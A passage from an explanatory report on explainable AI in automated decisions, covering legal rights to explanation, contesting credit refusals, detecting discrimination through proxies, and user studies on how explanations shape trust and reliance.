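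The fine is not final, because Uber has appealed, and the company disputes the authority's account of its practices. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling, quotes a spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human reviews. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. Both accounts could be true of different periods, since the Dutch authority accepts that Uber has now stopped the violations.

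The authority relied on Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions, and on Article 13, which requires companies to inform people about such decisions when collecting their data. Both articles concern the process. Even if Uber had sent every blocked driver a perfectly faithful list of the features that raised suspicion, the authority's main objection would have remained, because no person had considered whether the suspicion was right.

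### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. Rijo reports that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions without one of the old exceptions, unless they use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. As safeguards, they must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules mostly concern the process and leave open how much of the outcome an organisation must explain. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account, but it does not bind them.

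The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions. In California, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions will have new duties from 1 January 2027. Consumers will be able to ask about the system's logic and how the business used its output.

Since the 1970s, Americans have had a right to reasons when they are refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Citing internal policy or a low score is not specific enough, and the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the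 report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said that lenders can't excuse themselves by arguing that their algorithm is too complex to explain. The duty comes from the act itself, so it doesn't depend on that statement.

The act requires a lender to explain the outcome, but not in much detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

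With a model that uses 300 features, someone has to choose those four. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest short become the reasons. Here is how this might work with invented figures for two factors:

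| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card balance | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 25 | 60 |

Compared with people who just passed, she falls 25 points short on her card balance and 10 on her years in the job, so her card balance is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 30 and 45, so the main reason is her years in the job. The choice of a baseline in SHAP raises the same problem. Either answer would be accurate and lawful, but the first would suggest that she pay down her card and the second that she wait a few years.

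## Does an explanation give someone grounds to contest a decision?

An applicant told to pay down her credit card or wait a few years knows how to improve her chances next time. She still doesn't know whether the bank was right to refuse her, and she needs different information to contest the refusal.

### Justification, recourse and contestability

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes that explanations can serve: justification, recourse and contestability. Justification concerns whether an organisation should be using the model. Explanations for recourse help a person get a different decision in future. Explanations for contestability give her information she can use to demand that the organisation revoke a decision it has already made.

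Developers and the bank have to justify the model, and they do so with its record over thousands of applicants. But an applicant who challenges a single decision has to find the mistake herself, and the bank may prefer that she not find it.

Suppose the bank tells our applicant that she would have got the loan if she had paid off her credit card. This is useful as recourse, but it treats the refusal as correct and leaves it to her to become a better risk. To contest the decision, she would have to argue that the refusal was wrong, perhaps because the card balance belongs to someone else.

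Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that such advice takes decisions "as a given" and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from designers to the people affected. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, imagines a child protection system that tells parents what to change if they want to keep their child, such as moving home or getting mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

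Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review of a decision from the stronger evidence needed to overturn it. Information that shows a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review, and their definition of contestability requires only this lower standard.

### The argument from intuition

Many people hope explanations will expose mistakes, and Selbst and Barocas describe how this is supposed to work. The explanation shows what the model relied on, and a person uses her own knowledge to judge whether that makes sense. The pneumonia model would have alarmed anyone who knows about asthma. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's score, she may reasonably suspect a fault, since larger loans are usually harder to repay.

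Selbst and Barocas think intuition works well for judging patterns that are obviously right or wrong, but not patterns that are merely strange. They imagine a pneumonia model that relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor would have no explanation for the connection, but it might still be real, and machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed.

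People can also too easily find a story that makes sense of an explanation. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the snow in the experiment with wolves and huskies, but they disagreed about which animal had been standing in it. The explanation would apparently have been just as convincing with either animal.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) conclude in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even if the person's intuition is correct, which is the best case for this argument, its conflict with the explanation doesn't show that the decision about her was wrong.

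They define a correct decision in two ways. A decision is *normatively* correct if it matches the fact the bank cares about, so the bank should approve exactly the people who would repay. It is *epistemically* correct if it matches the true probability of repayment given the person's features. Under this definition, the bank should approve someone with features x if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the probability that such a person would repay and τ is the bank's threshold.

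The bank has only a model's estimate of p(x), and the recorded features it enters into the model may contain mistakes. But suppose the score of 0.61 is exactly right, so that 61 of every 100 people with our applicant's features would repay. With a threshold of 0.70, refusing her is epistemically correct, but if she would have repaid, it is also normatively incorrect. Both definitions assess the decision by the bank's own aims, and neither covers whether those aims are fair.

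Freiesleben and colleagues use a small example with a single feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability of repaying is equal to x, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's score is 2x for values below 0.5 and 2 − 2x from there on, so it wrongly starts to fall halfway. Here are the results for five applicants:

| x (true probability) | Model's score | Decision | Epistemically correct? |
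| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refused | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approved | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approved | Yes |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approved | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refused | No |

An applicant refused a loan at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that she would have got it at 0.26. She feels that two such similar people should get the same decision, and she is right. But the mistake is the approval at 0.26, so her refusal was correct. For an applicant refused at 0.80, the counterfactual is 0.74, which is just as close, but here the refusal is the mistake. Neither applicant can tell from the closeness of the counterfactual whether her own refusal was wrong.

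LIME shows even less. At 0.60 it would show that a higher x lowers the score, which contradicts the correct intuition that a higher x is better. Some of the model's scores nearby must therefore be wrong, although the proof also requires LIME's straight line to fit the model closely. But everyone within 0.1 of this point still gets the right decision, because their scores are on the right side of the threshold.

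An anchor can conflict with a person's belief that certain facts are sufficient reason for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues found an anchor in German credit data that covered 83 training records, all of which the model refused. Ten of them also met a rule, based on savings and the length of the loan, under which they should have been approved. If the rule is correct, the model is wrong about those ten. But this doesn't help a refused applicant whom the rule doesn't cover, and an applicant it does cover can use the rule to show that her refusal was wrong without needing the anchor.

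In the same data, they found an applicant whom a model refused for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. This violates the intuitions that similar requests should get the same answer and that a larger loan should not be easier to get. But the refusal could be right and the approval wrong. This was also the most extreme case they found, and the model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree that was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often better models behave this way.

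Freiesleben and colleagues arrange the possible conclusions by strength, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the person can argue | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether she would repay | Neglected overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given her features | Predictive multiplicity; wrong feature values |
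| Somewhere contestability | A decision is wrong for her or for someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor, with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | A score is wrong for her or for someone with similar features | LIME, with a correct intuition |

They regard the two lowest levels as a very weak signal, since most models make errors somewhere. That is fair when deciding whether to overturn a decision. But a refusal that becomes an approval when the applicant asks for 38 more seems a good enough reason for a loan officer to look at the file, which is all Huang and Grote's lower standard requires.

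### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices would produce a different model. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data, changing only these choices, and 40 of them would approve our applicant. Then 60 models are wrong about her if she should get the loan and 40 are wrong if she shouldn't, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

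The disagreement among the 100 models is a strong reason to doubt how the bank decides cases like hers, but it doesn't show that her refusal was wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, all 60 models that refuse her are right, including the bank's. The 40% figure would have been the same if the bank had used one of the models that approve her. The disagreement therefore seems a better reason to send her file to a loan officer than to reverse the decision automatically. Agreement wouldn't prove that a refusal is right either, because all 100 models could have learned the same mistake from the data.

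*Wrong feature values* give an applicant more direct grounds to contest a decision. Suppose the bank's records show a card close to its limit, but the applicant can prove that she paid it off before she applied. The bank corrects the balance and runs the model again, and her score rises from 0.61 to 0.72. By the bank's own standard, she should have got the loan. To keep refusing her, the bank would have to question the model it used to make the original decision.

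If the corrected score were only 0.66, the refusal would stand despite the mistake. To find out whether the correction would change the decision, she needs to see the facts the bank recorded and have the model run on the correct ones. After the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, EU law at least entitles her to know which data the company used.

*Neglected overruling evidence* is a relevant fact that the model never considered. Imagine that our applicant's brother will guarantee the loan, but the bank's form has no box for guarantors. Here are some invented figures for 100 people with the same features as hers:

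| | People | Would repay | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a guarantor | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Without a guarantor | 80 | 43 | 0.54 |
| All | 100 | 61 | 0.61 |

The refusal was justified given the features the bank used. Once the bank knows about the guarantor, the probability is 0.90 and it should approve her.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are exactly right. But the proof guarantees this only for a threshold of 0.5. A bank with a threshold of 0.70 turns away many people who would probably repay, because it considers a default worse than a lost customer. With more evidence, it could make more wrong decisions, though their expected total cost would not rise, given how the bank weighs the two errors.

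The bank probably has no figures on guarantors, because it never asked about them. The applicant then has to argue that her brother's guarantee makes enough difference, and the two sides negotiate. A student accused of cheating with AI is in a better position, because her drafts and the document's version history are evidence about something that has already happened, whereas nobody can yet know whether a borrower will repay.

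### Which mistakes can counterfactuals reveal?

A counterfactual may help someone find evidence like this, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote examine several kinds of mistake to see when a counterfactual would help.

Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below 35%, and she knows hers is 30%, she will spot the mistake. But the bank might instead tell her that she would have qualified with a larger deposit, which could be equally true, and she would never find out about the error. Huang and Grote point out that it would be easier and more reliable to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

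A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Yaojun is a vegan, and a hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. This makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helped him only because he knew enough medicine to see what was wrong with it. His diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence.

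A single counterfactual can be enough to start a discrimination challenge if changing only a forbidden feature, such as race, would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote argue that this holds even if some other, smaller change would also have changed it. The right counterfactual can be hard to find because it may involve changing several features at once. A woman might learn that she would still have been rejected if she were white, and also if she were a man, but that a white man with her qualifications would have got an interview. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

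Recourse advice is unlikely to reveal this, because it focuses on features that people can change. If the organisation chooses which counterfactuals to provide, it can also leave out the embarrassing ones.

### Letting people test the model

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker's help. Aisha could enter the correct ratio, for example, and Yaojun's case worker might know which medical conditions to ask about.

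*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a similar scheme in more detail. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. In one example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would not automatically have to reverse the rejection, but it would have to justify the difference.

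People could game the system by using their queries to find changes that raise their score without making them better borrowers. Stewart relies on the limit of 50 queries per person to prevent this, but an adviser with 1,000 refused clients could pool 50,000 queries. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people would find it easier to exploit the system. An organisation could also cheat by making the model behave better during tests, as some car makers have done in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and records of whether the system handles test queries differently.

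**Privacy and trade secrets.** With enough answers from a model, someone can reconstruct it or infer sensitive information from it. Limiting queries makes this harder but also reduces a person's chance of finding the evidence she needs. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that query access could expose business secrets, training many equally good models is demanding, and reading everyone's additional evidence could be expensive. They reply that the right to contest a decision may otherwise be meaningless, and that an organisation that can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. Some checks take little work, though. A bank can show an applicant her record and rerun the model once without giving her 50 queries.

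**The burden on the person.** Someone who has just lost a job or a benefit may not have the time or knowledge to investigate a model. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes. They were asked to imagine that a system designed for Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday rentals. Participants wanted to discuss the information with officials and outside advisers, to get support from the authority and from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible. The city had not put the system into use, so their answers reflect expectations rather than experience of a real challenge.

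Stewart would reduce the work by offering a standard set of 10 to 15 tests that run automatically on request, a plain-language report of the results, and publicly funded help for harder cases. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface designed to help social counsellors understand and contest the output of a welfare fraud detection system. Such help costs money, but without it the people most likely to use their queries well are those who could already afford a lawyer.

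Pamuk would place less responsibility on individuals. She wants governments to justify the whole system, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, in terms the public can understand and challenge. This could expose faults that no single applicant would notice, but it wouldn't correct the card balance in one woman's file. A case worker could help with both, since finding the same mistake in ten people's files would provide evidence about the system as well as about each case.

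## Can explanations show that a model discriminates?

Many researchers hope that explanations will expose discrimination as well as individual mistakes. They reason that if people can see what a model relies on, they can see whether it relies on sex or ethnicity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), an overview of the field, lists fairness among the benefits, on the grounds that explanation methods can help to uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions for every group.

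*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed claims about explanations and fairness in 175 articles and found that many were vague or went beyond what the methods can do. Some articles called a model fair if it did not explicitly use protected features. Others took a low attribution for a protected feature as a guarantee of equal results for different groups, but the results can still differ.

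### Protected features, proxies and results

A protected feature is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law forbids a lender to hold against an applicant. A model can use a protected feature directly if that feature is among its inputs, or indirectly through a proxy feature, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. Whatever features the model uses, its results may be unequal, such as approving a smaller share of women than of men.

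Suppose a lender approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2. It has 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

| Group | Postcode 1 (approved) | Postcode 2 (refused) | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Y | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Group membership is not an input, so its attribution is zero for all 200 applicants. Counting approvals by group shows a gap of 60 percentage points, and an auditor can do this without access to the model.

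An explanation can show which features the gap comes from. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average is 0.5, and SHAP gives postcode a value of +0.5 for everyone in postcode 1 and −0.5 for everyone in postcode 2. The average value for group X is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, and for group Y it is −0.3. The difference of 0.6 is the whole gap in approval rates. With 300 features, the same calculation would divide the gap in average scores among them, which would help a developer who wanted to reduce the gap.

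But the developer needs to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to work out these averages, and anyone who knows that can count the approvals in each group directly. A refused applicant from group Y learns only that her postcode lowered her score. Unless she knows which groups live in which postcodes, she has no reason to suspect that postcode is a proxy for group.

The attributions also don't show whether the lender has a good reason to use postcodes. They would be the same whether everyone in postcode 2 was certain to default or postcode had nothing to do with repayment. In the second case, the lender would be turning away 80% of the good borrowers in group Y and only 20% of those in group X.

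Conversely, using a protected feature may make a model fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from a standardised test. Some students can afford coaching and a second attempt, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may predict their success better. An auditor looking only for protected features with a non-zero attribution would flag this model but pass the postcode lender's.

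### Can people spot a biased model?

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice proxies. They asked 350 people to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time, with advice from a model that was biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. In both versions, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

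More than half of the participants also saw a chart showing how much each feature had influenced the prediction. The researchers did not mention fairness until each participant had judged ten applicants. The table compares participants who saw the chart with those who did not.

| Effect of adding explanations | Gender shown | University shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | Down 0.89 | No significant change |
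| Share of women accepted | Down 13 points | Down 7 points |
| Share of men accepted | No significant change | No significant change |

The explanations exposed the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, they led participants to accept fewer women. Some participants justified agreeing with the model by writing that a woman from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

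The researchers then told everyone that the model favoured men, and told some of those who saw universities which ones were associated with women. Among people who had explanations and universities, those who got both facts rated the model 0.66 points less fair than before and accepted 10 percentage points more women. A count of outcomes and information about the proxy helped them, and the explanation contained neither. Even then, their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither explanations nor these facts.

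Gender and university were artificial additions to real loan data, but a real proxy could well be harder to spot, because the name of a women's college is at least a clue. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but still didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the model was biased.

People don't reliably recognise bias even when an explanation shows them the protected feature. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed explanations of a loan model to 818 people. Most saw a model that used sex, and one pair of applicants differed only in sex but got different decisions. Adding explicit values for each feature's influence to a set of graphs raised perceived bias by only 0.22 standard deviations.

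Kaufman and colleagues also compared this model with one they had trained to treat men and women alike. Perceived bias was 0.33 standard deviations lower for the fair model. Keeping the unfair model but showing people a chart with extra graphs instead of a plainer one lowered perceived bias almost as much, by 0.27 standard deviations. Some participants called even the fair model discriminatory, because sex and age were among its inputs. People also saw much less bias when they expected the model to give them a loan, or agreed that it should not give them one.

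More information can make bias harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed eight of its predictions to 83 people. Of the 28 who saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that also saw accuracy statistics, with or without charts and profiles of similar candidates.

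All the added information was true. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody in any group worked out exactly which features the model used. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance, so the study is not evidence against SHAP, which would have pointed to race and gender. But the study shows that a lender could give someone a page of accurate facts and leave them less likely to notice discrimination.

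### Showing people the bias itself

Another approach is to tell people how biased the model is while they make decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to decide whether to grant parole. Each person made decisions under three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias and the features behind it. The gap in the table is the absolute difference between the shares of Black and white candidates to whom a participant denied parole.

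| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap | Gap expected from coin tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided judgement did, and marginally fairer than recommendations alone did. But people made more decisions in some conditions than in others, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The last column gives the average gap for someone who tossed a fair coin for each candidate, and that gap falls in almost exactly the same way.

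The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. Even so, this gap fell by about as much as it would by chance, so the fall is weak evidence that the chart helped. The researchers also generated the charts from random numbers, so the experiment could not test whether an explanation method would measure a real model's bias correctly.

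### Searching explanations with software

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect hate speech. For each comment, they measured how much weight attribution methods gave to words that name a group, such as "Muslim" or "female". They then replaced those words with the names of other groups and recorded how much the prediction changed. With the best attribution methods, the two measures generally agreed well, so a high attribution was a useful sign of a biased prediction. But attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

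These comments named the group openly, so the experiment did not test proxies. Swapping the word tests for discrimination more directly than attribution does. Attributions are more useful for choosing which of many words or features to test.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a method that can detect proxies. A second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, takes only the SHAP values for each decision as input and predicts the person's group. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. For the postcode lender, it could predict X whenever postcode counted in someone's favour and Y whenever it counted against them, and be right 80% of the time.

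A count would have caught that lender anyway. The inspector is more useful when differences between the groups cancel out. Suppose another lender gives 0.2 points for living in postcode 1 and 0.2 for having a permanent job. In group X, 80% live in postcode 1 and 20% have permanent jobs, and in group Y the percentages are reversed. Both groups average 0.2 points, so comparing their averages shows no difference. But someone who gained points for postcode and none for work is probably from group X, and the inspector can learn this.

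Ferrara counts this as unequal treatment even if approval rates are the same. That standard is strict, because the inspector would also react to income if one group earned more, although income is relevant to repayment. Elsewhere in the thesis, Ferrara acknowledges that a difference between groups can come from a legitimate feature, and proposes a separate test of whether the model ranks members of one group lower than others with the same relevant features. That test needs the model's inputs and rankings but no explanations.

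### Worse explanations for some groups

An explanation method can itself treat groups unequally. Deck and colleagues cite two papers from 2022, by Balagopalan and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, which argue that it is unfair for explanations to be more faithful for some groups than for others. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also report evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities, and describe one way imbalanced data can lead to this.

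An average can hide the problem. Suppose a bank explains its decisions with a simple model that agrees with the real one for 90% of 1,000 applicants. These invented figures show how that 90% could arise:

| Group | Applicants | Explanation model agrees | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Y | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A method that minimises the average error can reduce it more by fitting the 900 applicants than by fitting the 100 in group Y. Even if the bank approves both groups at the same rate, an applicant from group Y is much more likely to get a wrong explanation of the bank's decision. She may then change the wrong thing before reapplying, or fail to notice a mistake she could have contested. An auditor looking for discrimination against group Y would also be relying on the least accurate explanations. The bank should therefore report the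 explanations' faithfulness separately for each group.

Faithful explanations can be unequal too. Deck and colleagues discuss research on how much people have to change to get a different decision. Two groups can have equal approval rates even if refused applicants from one typically need another 500 euros in savings to be approved and those from the other need 5,000. Popoola and Sheppard add that groups may differ in how well they can understand an explanation and act on it, and say that no existing metric measures this.

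They also imagine two applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get loans, but the explanations show that debt counted more heavily against one of them. Either the model treats them differently or the explanation method is wrong. The explanations alone don't show which is true, so someone has to test the model.

### What the law requires

Under EU law, discrimination is direct when members of a protected group are treated less favourably because of a criterion that refers to a prohibited ground, such as ethnicity. It is indirect when the criterion that disadvantages them seems neutral. El-Sharif (2022) explains this distinction in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods*, where he summarises a legal analysis he wrote with Daniel Vale and Muhammed Ali. The postcode lender's rule could count as indirect discrimination if X and Y were ethnic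 groups.

El-Sharif and his co-authors argue that post hoc methods can't establish on their own that a model does not discriminate. The law concerns how groups fare compared with each other, which these methods are not designed to show. Their explanations may also be unfaithful to the model, change from one run to the next, or rest on a false assumption that features are independent. Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. The lender also usually produces the explanations and could choose ones that make an unfair model look fair.

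El-Sharif still considers the methods useful, especially while developers are designing a model. They can help identify what to investigate, even if they can't settle whether the model discriminates. If an explanation attributes a decision to sex, that is a good reason to change the sex on some applications and run them through the model again. If the decisions change, that is much stronger evidence of direct discrimination than the attribution was.

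For indirect discrimination, it makes more sense to start by comparing approval rates. Once an auditor knows that the two groups' rates are 80% and 20%, she can use SHAP to identify the postcode as a possible source of the gap. She can then ask the lender to justify using it and to train a new model without it. If the new model approves the two groups at about the same rates as before, it is probably using another proxy.

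## How do explanations change what their readers believe and do?

An auditor can test an explanation by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, but a loan officer with forty files has to decide quickly whether to follow the model, and an applicant has to decide whether to accept the result. Explanations influence both decisions and sometimes make them worse, even when nobody means to mislead.

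### Trust, understanding and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system. Understanding is knowing how the system behaves. Reliance is what a person does with the system's advice, and it is *appropriate* if the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice.

Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. He can only approve or refuse, so whenever he rejects wrong advice he makes the right decision. These invented figures show how explanations might affect him:

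| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| Explanations that persuade | 68 | 14 | 82 | 74 |
| Explanations that expose mistakes | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

In the second row he follows the model more often and would probably say he trusts it more, but his decisions are no better. A researcher who measured only his trust or how often he agreed with the model would prefer the second row to the third.

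People can trust a system more without relying on it more appropriately. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who trusted the system more were better at switching to its advice when the advice was right, but worse at keeping their own correct answer when the advice was wrong.

Many studies ask people how well they understand a system. This is a poor measure, because someone who has misread a chart can feel as confident as someone who has read it correctly. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical empirical study on black-box explanations in AI*, used a representative consumer panel and concluded that researchers should test behaviour as well as ask for opinions. One such test is to have people predict the model's next output.

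### The flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues used this test in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a model, a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and the rest had no model. Some of those with a model could see its weights, while others saw only the price it predicted.

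These were interpretable models of the kind Rudin recommends, so they needed no post hoc explanation. The two versions predicted the same rounded price for almost every flat, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better by a test that did not rely on their own opinion. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary flats they should have followed it more, because the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

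The researchers chose the last flat to make the model fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the flat much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price *less* than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the mistake was on their screens. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average.

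The researchers suspected that people were too busy reading the weights to notice the odd flat, and two further experiments support this. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat themselves before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than similar groups had before. In the fourth, some people saw a note that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

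The participants were lay people, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. But the result casts doubt on the view that an interpretable model lets its users catch its mistakes, because the participants could have caught this one and a one-line warning helped them more than seeing the weights did.

### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

Early experiments often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study of income prediction, people were right 65% of the time on their own and 73% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. When the AI is much better, anything that makes people agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they can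 tell good advice from bad.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence (its estimated chance of being right), and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out, and for the logic questions it was a short argument adapted from a test-preparation book.

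On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When LIME's highlights were added, accuracy was 88%, which is not a significant change. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the second row of the table above.

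Accuracy did not rise significantly even when one of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases in each review by hand to serve as the explanation. The researchers also tried having the AI explain both possible answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but they had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Still, on the logic questions, 63% of people who saw these adaptive explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

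### Doctors and a biased model

Doctors might do better than crowd workers because they know far more about their work than crowd workers know about beer reviews. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, with clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes the task in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

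The clinicians judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with it. Some of the AI's predictions came from a standard model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Some clinicians saw only the predictions, while others also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they used the standard model with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and explanations did not restore it. The explanations explicitly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

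In the experiment with wolves and huskies, by contrast, most students recognized that the classifier was bad once LIME had highlighted the snow. They had taken a course in machine learning, and their task was to judge the classifier, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose a patient. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of bone will realize something is wrong only if she stops to ask why a model looking for pneumonia would use bone.

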